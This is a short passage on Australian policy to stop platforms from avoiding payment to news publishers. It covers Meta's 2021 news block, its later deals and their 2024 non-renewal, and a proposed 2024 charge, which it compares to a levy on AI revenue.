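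Australia has tried to stop platforms from avoiding payment by dropping news. Meta blocked news there for about a week in February 2021, until the government agreed to soften a similar law. Meta then signed agreements with publishers, but announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew them. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, with a deduction for what they paid publishers. A levy on all AI revenue would work the same way.
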